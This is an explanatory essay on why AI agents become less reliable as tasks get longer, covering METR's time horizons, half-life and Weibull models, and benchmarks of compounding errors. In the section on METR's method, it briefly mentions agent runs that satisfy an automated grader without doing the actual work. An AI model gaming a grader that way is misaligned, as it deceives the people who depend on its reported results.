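Repeating one task shows how much an agent's results vary. To measure how its success rate falls as the work gets longer, researchers compare short tasks with long ones. The best-known data come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a stated success rate. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent usually finishes much faster than the person.

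### From human working time to a time horizon

METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that took three people one, two and four hours counts as a two-hour task.

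METR requires a task to be one connected piece of work. It would count a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

An agent then attempts each task six times. Software grades the results, and people review runs that may have satisfied the grader without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve to the success rates. For a task that takes a person time t, the curve gives:

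success = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

T50 is the 50% horizon, because the success probability is 1/2 when t equals T50. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of time, the success probability follows an S-shaped logistic curve. Solving for the t at which it is 80% gives an 80% horizon of T50 × (1/4)^(1/β).

The fitted curve has only two parameters, so the 50% and 80% horizons aren't separate measurements. If a new model solves more of the very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the 80% horizon can shrink even if the model does no worse on short tasks. METR (2026) lists this among the method's limitations and describes the 80% horizon as something of an afterthought.

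Tasks near a model's 50% horizon can have very different success rates. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each task had a 50% chance of success, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

### Horizons from four minutes to sixteen hours

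In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The first four rows below come from that release. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, which METR tested in February.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
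| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its task-length graph. Marcus writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the top of the graph was at 16 hours after this update. On the day of the update, METR also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

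The 80% horizons are much shorter than the 50% horizons, about a fifth as long in the original paper. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was a little over an hour. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives four hours for Mythos Preview.

The intervals are wide because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest. METR's David Rein stressed that the Opus 4.6 measurement is "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

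The measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when METR changed the task set and the software that runs it. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

METR's more recent update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), goes beyond time horizons and reports that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

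### A half-life for agents

Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. METR partly agrees, saying that some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. But if we knew exactly how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, we could use the 50% horizon to calculate how long a task the agent can do at 98% or 99%.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggests a very simple model in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay on the website of the research group Forethought. In this model, each agent has a roughly constant hazard rate per minute of human working time. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far.

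If the hazard rate is h, the chance of getting through a task of length t is e^(−ht). Success falls to one half when t is ln(2)/h. That length is the agent's half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay, and it equals the 50% horizon. The curve can then be written as:

S(t) = 2^(−t / T50)

The half-life model is the p^n formula with human minutes in place of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds on 50% of one-day tasks would succeed on 25% of two-day tasks.

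To find the longest task an agent can do with success rate s, set S(t) equal to s and solve:

T(s) = T50 × ln(s) / ln(0.5)

For an agent with a 12-hour half-life, this gives:

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 1 minute |

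Under the half-life model, each additional nine of reliability beyond 99% cuts the length of task an agent can complete that reliably by a factor of about ten. An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person a day and a half of work would therefore reach 99.9% only on tasks that take a person a minute.

The half-life model also predicts how long reliability lags behind capability. The 99% horizon must double about 6.1 times to reach the current 50% horizon. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, that takes about 3.6 years, and each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) adds about two more. Time Horizon 1.1 puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, which shortens the lag to 2.2 years, plus 14 months for each additional nine.

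Ord found that an exponential curve fitted METR's data for six agents about as well as METR's logistic curve, better for some agents and worse for others. Ord considered the exponential the more plausible starting point because it has one adjustable parameter, while the logistic has two. Using only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the exponential model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is close to METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

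The 50% and 80% horizons also doubled at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days respectively. That fits a hazard rate that halves every seven months, but Ord notes that it would fit any other curve equally well if better models stretch the curve without changing its shape.

Ord called the results only suggestive. He compared the curves by eye, without a formal test, and made no claim about other kinds of tasks. He also noted that the people who attempted METR's tasks clearly didn't follow the model. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate predicts 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%.

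People may be better than agents at correcting their own mistakes. Ord also suggests that human success rates may fall more slowly with task length because the data combine people of different ability. A mixture of constant hazard rates produces a curve that falls more slowly than any single exponential.

### Letting the hazard rate change

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool in the study of survival times, to METR's data:

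S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^κ)

Here λ is the task length at which the success rate has fallen to 37%, and κ determines how the hazard rate changes during a task. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has got through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

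Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model. The best models mostly had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while people had about 0.37. More capable models had lower hazard rates overall, but κ had no clear relationship with model size or capability. Hamilton takes this to mean that AI developers have made agents fail less often without making them more like people, who rarely fail late in a task after a good start.

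The table shows what κ means for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours:

| κ | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 hours 52 minutes | 10 minutes | 6% |
| 0.7 | 2 hours 23 minutes | 1 minute 42 seconds | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 hour 15 minutes | 9 seconds | 25% |
| 0.37 | 34 minutes | half a second | 31% |

For the same 50% horizon, a low κ makes an agent more likely to finish very long tasks but shortens its horizon at high reliability. An agent with a κ of 0.5 is four times as likely to finish a 48-hour task as Ord's model predicts, but its 99% horizon is nearly 70 times shorter than the model predicts.

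The last row describes someone who can do a 12-hour task half the time but reaches 99% reliability only on tasks that take half a second. This is a reason to be cautious about applying these curves at the extremes. METR also says that the people in its tests often failed for reasons that weren't relevant to the task. Such failures would lower the success rate even on short tasks and make κ look smaller than it is.

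Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well. Each was the better fit for seven of the 14 models, and a combined analysis slightly favored the logistic. The two curves are almost the same between success rates of 20% and 80%, where most of the useful data lie. They differ more at the extremes, but Hamilton estimates that telling them apart there would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

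In a reply, Ord accepts that the hazard rate probably does fall. He is convinced by the fact that κ is significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone didn't persuade him, because adding a second parameter always improves the fit. He slightly prefers the Weibull to the logistic because he finds it more plausible. He notes that the fitted Weibull gives a 99% horizon about a twentieth as long as the logistic's, and concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain, even though much useful work requires that level of reliability.

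METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Fitting one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and nearly all of them would have to be free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, a perfect agent would score 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

### Claude Opus 4.6 as a test

Opus 4.6 doesn't fit the half-life model well. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours, so the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, more than three times the actual estimate of 70 minutes. That estimate implies a half-life of 3.6 hours, which is below METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon.

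A Weibull curve can pass through both points. The ratio of the two horizons is:

T80 / T50 = 0.322^(1/κ)

The ratio of 70 minutes to 12 hours is 0.097, which gives a κ of 0.49, between Hamilton's values for the best models and the value for people.

This result supports only tentative conclusions. If the true 50% horizon were at the bottom of METR's interval, 5.3 hours, and the 80% horizon stayed at 70 minutes, κ would be 0.75, an ordinary value for a model. The wide gap between the two horizons could also come from METR's logistic curve, which becomes flatter when a model solves a few more of the longest tasks. The gap hasn't widened steadily as models have improved. With horizons of four hours at 80% and sixteen hours at 50%, Mythos Preview would have an 80%-to-50% ratio of 0.25, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and a κ of about 0.8.

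Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a κ closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. But its estimated κ was similar to other models', which he attributed partly to noise.

### Why a falling hazard rate need not mean that agents recover

METR's data record only whether each run passed at the end, and the curve comes from comparing short tasks with different, longer ones. So although a κ below 1 suggests an agent that settles into a task, notices its mistakes and becomes less likely to fail as it goes, the data don't show this directly.

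Suppose that an agent never gets better or worse during a task, but that some tasks suit it and others don't. On 30% of tasks it has a half-life of 54 minutes, and on the other 70% it has a half-life of 25 hours. If both kinds are equally common at every length, its overall success rate is:

S(t) = 0.3 × 2^(−t / 0.9 hours) + 0.7 × 2^(−t / 25 hours)

This gives a success rate of 80% on 70-minute tasks and 50% on 12-hour tasks, the same as Opus 4.6. A Weibull curve fitted to those two points has a κ of 0.49, which implies a falling hazard rate, even though the agent's hazard rate is constant within each task.

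The overall hazard rate falls because failures remove the difficult tasks first. The average rate is about 0.25 per hour at the start. By hour 12 the agent has failed almost all of the difficult tasks, and the average for the remaining tasks is below 0.03 per hour. The overall rate at time t is the average of the individual rates, with each kind of task weighted by its share of the runs that haven't yet failed. Its rate of change is minus the variance of those individual rates. A variance is never negative, so for any mix of tasks the overall rate must fall unless every remaining task has the same hazard rate.

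GPT-5's results make a mix of easy and hard tasks likely. It always solved a third of the tasks around its horizon and never solved another third, so tasks of the same length differ enormously in difficulty for an agent. Thinkingbox's pass^20 scores stayed far above the 20th power of its single-run scores for the same reason. However, this mix may explain all or only part of the falling hazard rate, and agents could still be recovering from some of their errors.

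Comparing four curves for Opus 4.6 shows how little two horizons reveal about the extremes:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 48-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate, 12-hour half-life | 3 hours 52 minutes | 10 minutes | 6% |
| Mix of two half-lives | 70 minutes | 2.4 minutes | 18% |
| Logistic | 70 minutes | 19 seconds | 30% |
| Weibull | 70 minutes | 7 seconds | 26% |

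All four have a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and the last three also have the same 80% horizon. But among those three, the longest 99% horizon is about 20 times the shortest.

Separating the explanations would take data on when runs go wrong. A tester could run the same long task many times and record when the agent made the mistake that caused each failure. Within a single task, the rate of these mistakes should stay steady if task difficulty explains everything, but fall if agents become less likely to make them as they go.

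Even a fall within one task could just mean that the hard part comes first. To test recovery directly, researchers could plant an error partway through a run and count how often the agent repairs it. They could also lengthen a task with steps of equal difficulty, as experiments that isolate single steps do.

### Repeated runs at four task lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested models repeatedly on tasks of different lengths. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided equally among four lengths: up to five minutes of human work, five to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to two hours, and two hours or more. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

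They gave partial credit because every model might fail almost all of the longest tasks, and a pass-or-fail score would then hide the differences between models. Each task has three to six subtasks with different weights. In one task, the agent has to speed up a program that makes too many database queries. It earns 25% of the credit for finding the cause, 35% for the fix, 20% for keeping the data intact and 20% for passing the tests.

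From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. The document-processing result is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard rate per human minute. If the chance of finishing a five-minute task were 0.74, the chance of finishing a two-hour task, which is 24 times as long, would be 0.74^24, or less than 0.1%. Partial credit makes the decline in average score smaller, but probably not by enough to explain a drop of only 0.03.

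In document work, human working time may be a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to go wrong. Converting a thousand rows takes a person much longer than converting ten, but an agent can write one short program for either. Khanal and colleagues therefore estimated the number of tool calls for each task separately from its human time. The human times are also estimates, which they checked against their own times on a sample of tasks.

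Khanal and colleagues also divided the variance in success rates among longer tasks by the variance among short ones. The ratio was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle group. They interpret a high ratio as a sign of capability rather than instability, and simple arithmetic supports this interpretation. If a strong model always solves 95% of short tasks and half of long ones, and always fails the rest, the variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.25, a ratio of more than five. A weak model that goes from 50% to 10% has a ratio of about 0.4, because it fails nearly all the long tasks and its results there vary little.

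Model rankings changed by several places between medium and very long tasks, so a model chosen with a short test can be the wrong one for long work. A harness that gave the agent a memory of earlier events helped none of the ten models on long tasks.

The strongest models also had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19% of runs. Khanal and colleagues use the word for a shift from purposeful work to incoherent behavior, and they detect it from the last five tool calls. If a share p_i of those calls went to tool i, the entropy is:

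H = −Σ p_i ln(p_i)

Entropy is zero for five calls to one tool and 1.61 for five calls to five different tools. The detector reports a meltdown when entropy is high and has risen sharply from its value five calls earlier. Khanal and colleagues attribute the high meltdown rate to ambitious plans with many steps. Alternatively, the detector may be flagging some skilled work as confusion, since a capable agent may have good reason to use several tools in quick succession. It would also miss an agent stuck repeating a single call, though they count that behavior as a meltdown.

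### Benchmark tasks and real work

Naam argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real jobs. The evidence comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

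In October, agents failed more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours, though METR had put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours in February. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating from METR's benchmark gives 80% horizons 33 times as long as Naam's figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

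OpenAI's figures also test the half-life model, because tasks in the second band are twice as long as those in the first. Under a constant hazard rate, October's 46% for the first band implies 0.46², or 21%, for the second, but the actual figure was 35%. For March, the model predicts 5%, and the actual figure was 13%. If all tasks are assumed to be at the midpoint of their band, κ is 0.47 for March and 0.44 for October, close to the value for Opus 4.6. Here too the cause may be a mix of tasks, especially if researchers hand over a long task only when they think it suits an agent.

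METR accepts much of Naam's objection. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while real jobs often involve other people and results that no program can grade. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests graded it. METR's task times also come from people who are new to the task, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, so a "two-hour task" at OpenAI may contain more work than one in METR's set.

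METR's main defense is that the trend matters more than any one model's horizon. An error that makes every horizon ten times too long leaves the doubling time unchanged. METR says its most important results were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the resulting forecast that agents will reach a horizon of one month of human work in about 2030.

Naam disputes the trend too, reporting that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's data predict. The published success rates roughly support METR at the 50% level. A Weibull curve through each month's two figures puts the 50% horizon at about 35 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. It therefore doubled about every four months, which is similar to METR's own figure since 2023. These estimates are not conclusive, because each curve has only two points and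 the March value is well below the shortest tasks in the table.

No single horizon can describe all of OpenAI's research work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

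## Long chains of simple steps, and agents that build on their own mistakes

In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that current language models are doomed to go wrong in long answers because they write one token at a time and build on whatever they have already written. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays right with probability (1 − e)^n. This is the p^n formula with tokens in place of steps, and it shrinks exponentially as n grows.

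The decline is exponential for any fixed error rate, but the argument doesn't establish how high the rate is. A model with an error rate of 0.007% per token would still get a 10,000-token answer right about half the time.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that tokens differ too much to share one error rate. A few key tokens carry the facts and the logic, and the rest follow almost automatically from grammar and context. In a message about a refund, the amount is a key token, while most of "sorry for the trouble" is not. If an answer of n tokens contains k key tokens, then:

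P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n − k)

Arbuzov and colleagues expect e_other to approach zero as context builds up, so nearly all the risk would come from the k key tokens. They also suggest that k grows more slowly than n, because even a book-length argument may depend on a limited number of decisions.

The reply depends on the second suggestion, but the evidence for it is weak. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. If that share stays at 9% as texts get longer, accuracy still falls exponentially, only about 11 times slower. A 10,000-token answer would have 900 key tokens, and with a 1% error rate on each, it would be right about once in 8,500 tries. If the number of key tokens, k, grew as the square root of the text length, n, there would be only 100 of them, and the answer would be right 37% of the time. Arbuzov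 and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

The other part of the reply is that models can correct their errors, which LeCun's formula doesn't allow for. Models often revise an earlier statement partway through an answer. But they can also continue fluently from a wrong key token. Researchers had studied this problem, called exposure bias, well before chatbots became popular. A model learns from correct text written by people, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) measured how these errors build up in text generation. It also found that perplexity, a standard score for how well a model predicts text, largely misses the build-up because it averages the error per step.

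### A running total

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model can carry out a long plan when it doesn't have to make the plan or know anything in advance. They gave the model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with only the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after both is 57.

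The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistake so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

They tested seven small and mid-sized open models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families. All but the smallest in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that failure rate. Turn accuracy fell as the chain grew, so accuracy on the early turns greatly overstated how long the models could go without a mistake.

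The models could look up numbers almost perfectly over long chains, and they could add pairs of numbers almost perfectly too. Accuracy fell slowly when the researchers supplied the numbers and asked only for a running total. It fell fastest when the models had to both look up each number and keep the total.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors on repetitive tasks build up faster than independent errors would. Accuracy usually dropped sharply between 10 and 300 items, which is far less text than the models can take in. The paper fits this pattern with a formula in which whether each answer is correct depends on whether all the others are. Without that dependence, the formula reduces to the usual exponential decline.

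### Planting mistakes in the history

The fall in turn accuracy may be due to the growing history being harder to process, whatever it contains, or to the model's own mistakes in that history leading it to make more. To test these explanations separately, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

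Both explanations were right. Even with a history free of errors, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors in the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. They propose that this happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and after many wrong answers, that is another wrong answer.

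Larger models solved only the first problem. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean history but still got worse as the share of planted errors rose.

The scoring could count a correction as an error, because a model that returned to the true total after an earlier mistake would fail that turn. But these models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps, so they had little chance of re-adding a hundred numbers.

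Self-conditioning can't explain a run's first mistake, because until then the history contains no mistakes. It therefore doesn't affect the success rate on tasks that a single error ruins, but it does make the average error rate misleading. Suppose an agent errs on 1% of steps while its history is clean and on 10% after its first mistake. Over 100 steps its average accuracy is 95.7%, which would imply that about 1% of runs are flawless (0.957^100). In fact 37% are, because the extra errors all fall in runs that have already failed.

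The effect matters more in tasks that allow some errors or let the agent repair them, because each mistake makes the next one more likely.

### What reasoning changes

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern of the earlier text. Another possible reason is that the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh. The researchers saw no sign in the reasoning that the model went back over earlier answers.

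Simpler fixes had mixed results. Asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't remove the effect. Asking them to recheck the total at every turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the history. The reasoning models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the process. Keeping only the latest turns helped considerably, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on anything older.

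Sinha and colleagues then asked how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Models that answered immediately, including DeepSeek-V3, could add no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning version of the same model, could add over 100. Spending a similar number of tokens on many short answers and taking the most common one improved accuracy much less.

The formula n = ln(s) / ln(p), which gives the number of steps a model can complete at success rate s, turns these results into error rates. When errors are rare, ln(p) is very close to −(1 − p), so n is approximately ln(1/s) divided by the error rate. With s at 80%, the strongest models' results imply these error rates:

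| Model | Numbers added in one turn | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

In a short test, all four would look nearly perfect. By the same formula, a small gain in step accuracy adds more steps when the model is already accurate. Improving from 99.0% to 99.1% per step adds about eight steps to the chain a model can finish half the time, while improving from 99.8% to 99.9% adds almost 350. The chain doubles in length when step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5%, and doubles again at 99.75%, so each doubling needs only half the gain of the last. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that METR's steady doubling of task lengths is compatible with shrinking gains on short tests.

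These models date from 2025. An ordinary program can add 2,176 numbers without error. Sinha and colleagues consider progress on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because an agent's steps vary in difficulty and the right plan may change along the way.

### Programs that agents extend themselves

Deleting old messages can't remove a mistake from the work itself. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write a program and then extend it several times as the requirements grew. The first version of the benchmark has 20 problems, divided into 93 stages called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the earlier conversation. It never sees the tests.

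One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint only requires it to find text in Python files. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches by code structure, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. All seven set-ups that Orlanski and colleagues compared passed every test at the first two checkpoints. Some had written code that was easy to extend with new kinds of search, while others had hard-coded the first few kinds. At the third checkpoint, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 40 of 44 tests, and two of the OpenAI models passed only about half.

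Under strict grading, a checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all the new tests and all the earlier ones. Opus 4.6 had the highest strict solve rate of the 11 models, at 17.2%. Every model failed at least one checkpoint in every problem, and by the final checkpoint the average strict solve rate was 0.5%.

Old mistakes explain only part of that decline. Ignoring the earlier checkpoints' tests raises the rate for Opus 4.6 only from 17.2% to 21.5%, so most of its failures involved the new requirements. For GPT-5.3 Codex, the rate rises from 9.7% to 23.7%, which suggests that mistakes carried forward did more damage. The later requirements were themselves harder, too. Most of the decline came from error-handling tests, and agents had to infer some of the cases in these tests from the written requirements.

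EvoClaw, another coding benchmark cited by Orlanski and colleagues, provides better evidence that agents find it harder to continue their own work. Pass rates fell from 80% when agents did each task in isolation to 38% when they had to build on their own earlier code.

The agents' code also became messier over time. In one problem, Opus 4.6 kept adding to a single function, which grew from 84 lines to 1,099. Complexity became more concentrated in a few large functions in 80% of the runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated code rose in about 90%. Human projects showed much less of either.

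The evidence doesn't support blaming the messy code for the failed tests. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to avoid clutter and needless complexity, the initial share of redundant code fell by about a third, but the code still got worse at the same rate and no type of pass rate improved detectably. The measure of concentrated complexity also had almost no correlation with whether the next checkpoint passed. Messy code may still matter to the people who maintain it, or over more checkpoints than the three to eight in each problem.

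Newer models do somewhat better. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard uses an expanded version with 36 problems and 196 checkpoints, so its scores aren't comparable with the original 17.2%:

| Model | Strict rate | Rate on the most basic tests | Redundant code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 67.3% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 66.8% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium effort | 14.3% | 74.0% | 35% |
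| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 72.5% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra, highest effort | 16.3% | 69.4% | 16% |

The share of GPT-6 Astra's code that is redundant is now close to that of a typical human project, but the model still fails five in six checkpoints under strict grading. Each row shows a single run of the benchmark, and a score near 15% on 196 checkpoints has a standard error of at least 2.5 points. The differences among the newer models could therefore be due to chance.

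### Twenty edits to the same document

Outside programming, a document rarely comes with tests that would reveal an agent's mistakes. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured the damage without writing answer keys. They gave a model an instruction to edit a document and then the instruction that reverses the edit, so a perfect model would end up with the original document.

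One of their documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit. The model first splits the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense. In a fresh session, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. Any missing payment or changed amount is an error the model introduced. The model never sees the original again, so it can't restore what it has lost.

The researchers used real documents from 52 fields, including crystallography, music notation and recipes, and added related files that the model didn't need. They chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits in total. A separate program for each field compares the meaning of the final document with that of the original. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it a lot.

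These are the average scores for five of the 19 models. The last column is the score that would remain if every round trip lost the same share as the first:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at a constant rate of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 0.04% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
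| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |

The three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. A short test would not have predicted this loss or the models' final order. Kimi K2.5 scored 91.1% after two edits, almost the same as GPT-5, but finished nearly 16 points ahead of it, at 64.1%.

The losses were smaller than a constant rate implies, and kept slowing. After 100 edits, GPT-5.4 still scored 58.7%, where a constant rate would have left about 5%. The mix of documents probably explains much of this, as it does with pass^k. Some documents survive nearly every edit, while others lose most of their content early and have little left to lose. The later rounds also repeated the same few edits, which may do less new damage.

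Most documents deteriorate suddenly, though the averages make the decline look gradual. Laban and colleagues found that models often completed round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. These severe failures account for about 80% of the total loss. GPT-5.4 had at least one in 55% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 38%. The stronger models had fewer severe failures and had them later, but were no better at avoiding small errors.

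Weaker models did damage mostly by deleting content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. A reader would notice a missing page more easily than a wrong amount in a ledger of the right length.

Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4 finished with 91% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 60% on those of 10,000. Its main score was 71.5%. Removing the unneeded files raised that to 77.8%, while giving the model tools to edit files and run code lowered it slightly, to 68.3%. However, Laban and colleagues used only a basic harness and chose edits that a short program couldn't do alone.

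This test is harsh in some ways, because few people ask for 20 sweeping changes without looking at the result, and most can go back to an earlier version. It is arguably lenient in another way, because a real edit usually has no reverse instruction that would expose the damage. A company could protect itself by keeping the original and comparing each new version with it.

The results also depend a lot on the type of document. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98%, the researchers' standard for safe delegation, in only 11 of the 52 fields. Progress has been fast, as the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 came out 16 months apart. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current models may lose considerably less.

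### Errors that an agent can survive

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied how failures change as tasks get longer. They collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. To lengthen a task, they either inserted steps that no agent could skip or joined several tasks. They measured length by the fewest actions needed to complete the task, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't make a short task count as a long one.

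On longer tasks, poor planning and lost information became the main causes of failure. For example, the agent did things in the wrong order or forgot a restriction given at the start. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that larger models alone won't solve this and that agents need better planning and memory. A language model sorted the failures into seven overlapping types. Its labels agreed well with human experts' labels on 40 runs, but the experts agreed only moderately with each other, so the exact share of each type is uncertain.

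An agent is most likely to recover from an error that produces a visible sign. If a command fails because the agent lacks permission, the computer returns an error message, and the agent can try another way. Many current agents do this routinely, as Claude Opus 5 did in Thinkingbox. But in an example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, the agent overlooks the message and keeps issuing commands that depend on the change it failed to make.

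Other agents detect that something is wrong but keep repeating the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues searched notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks for mistakes that the agent had repeated until the run collapsed. They found them in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online store, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. One shopping agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant products. These figures depend on the researchers' own reading of the notes. Unlike the experiment that planted errors in a running total, they can't prove that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

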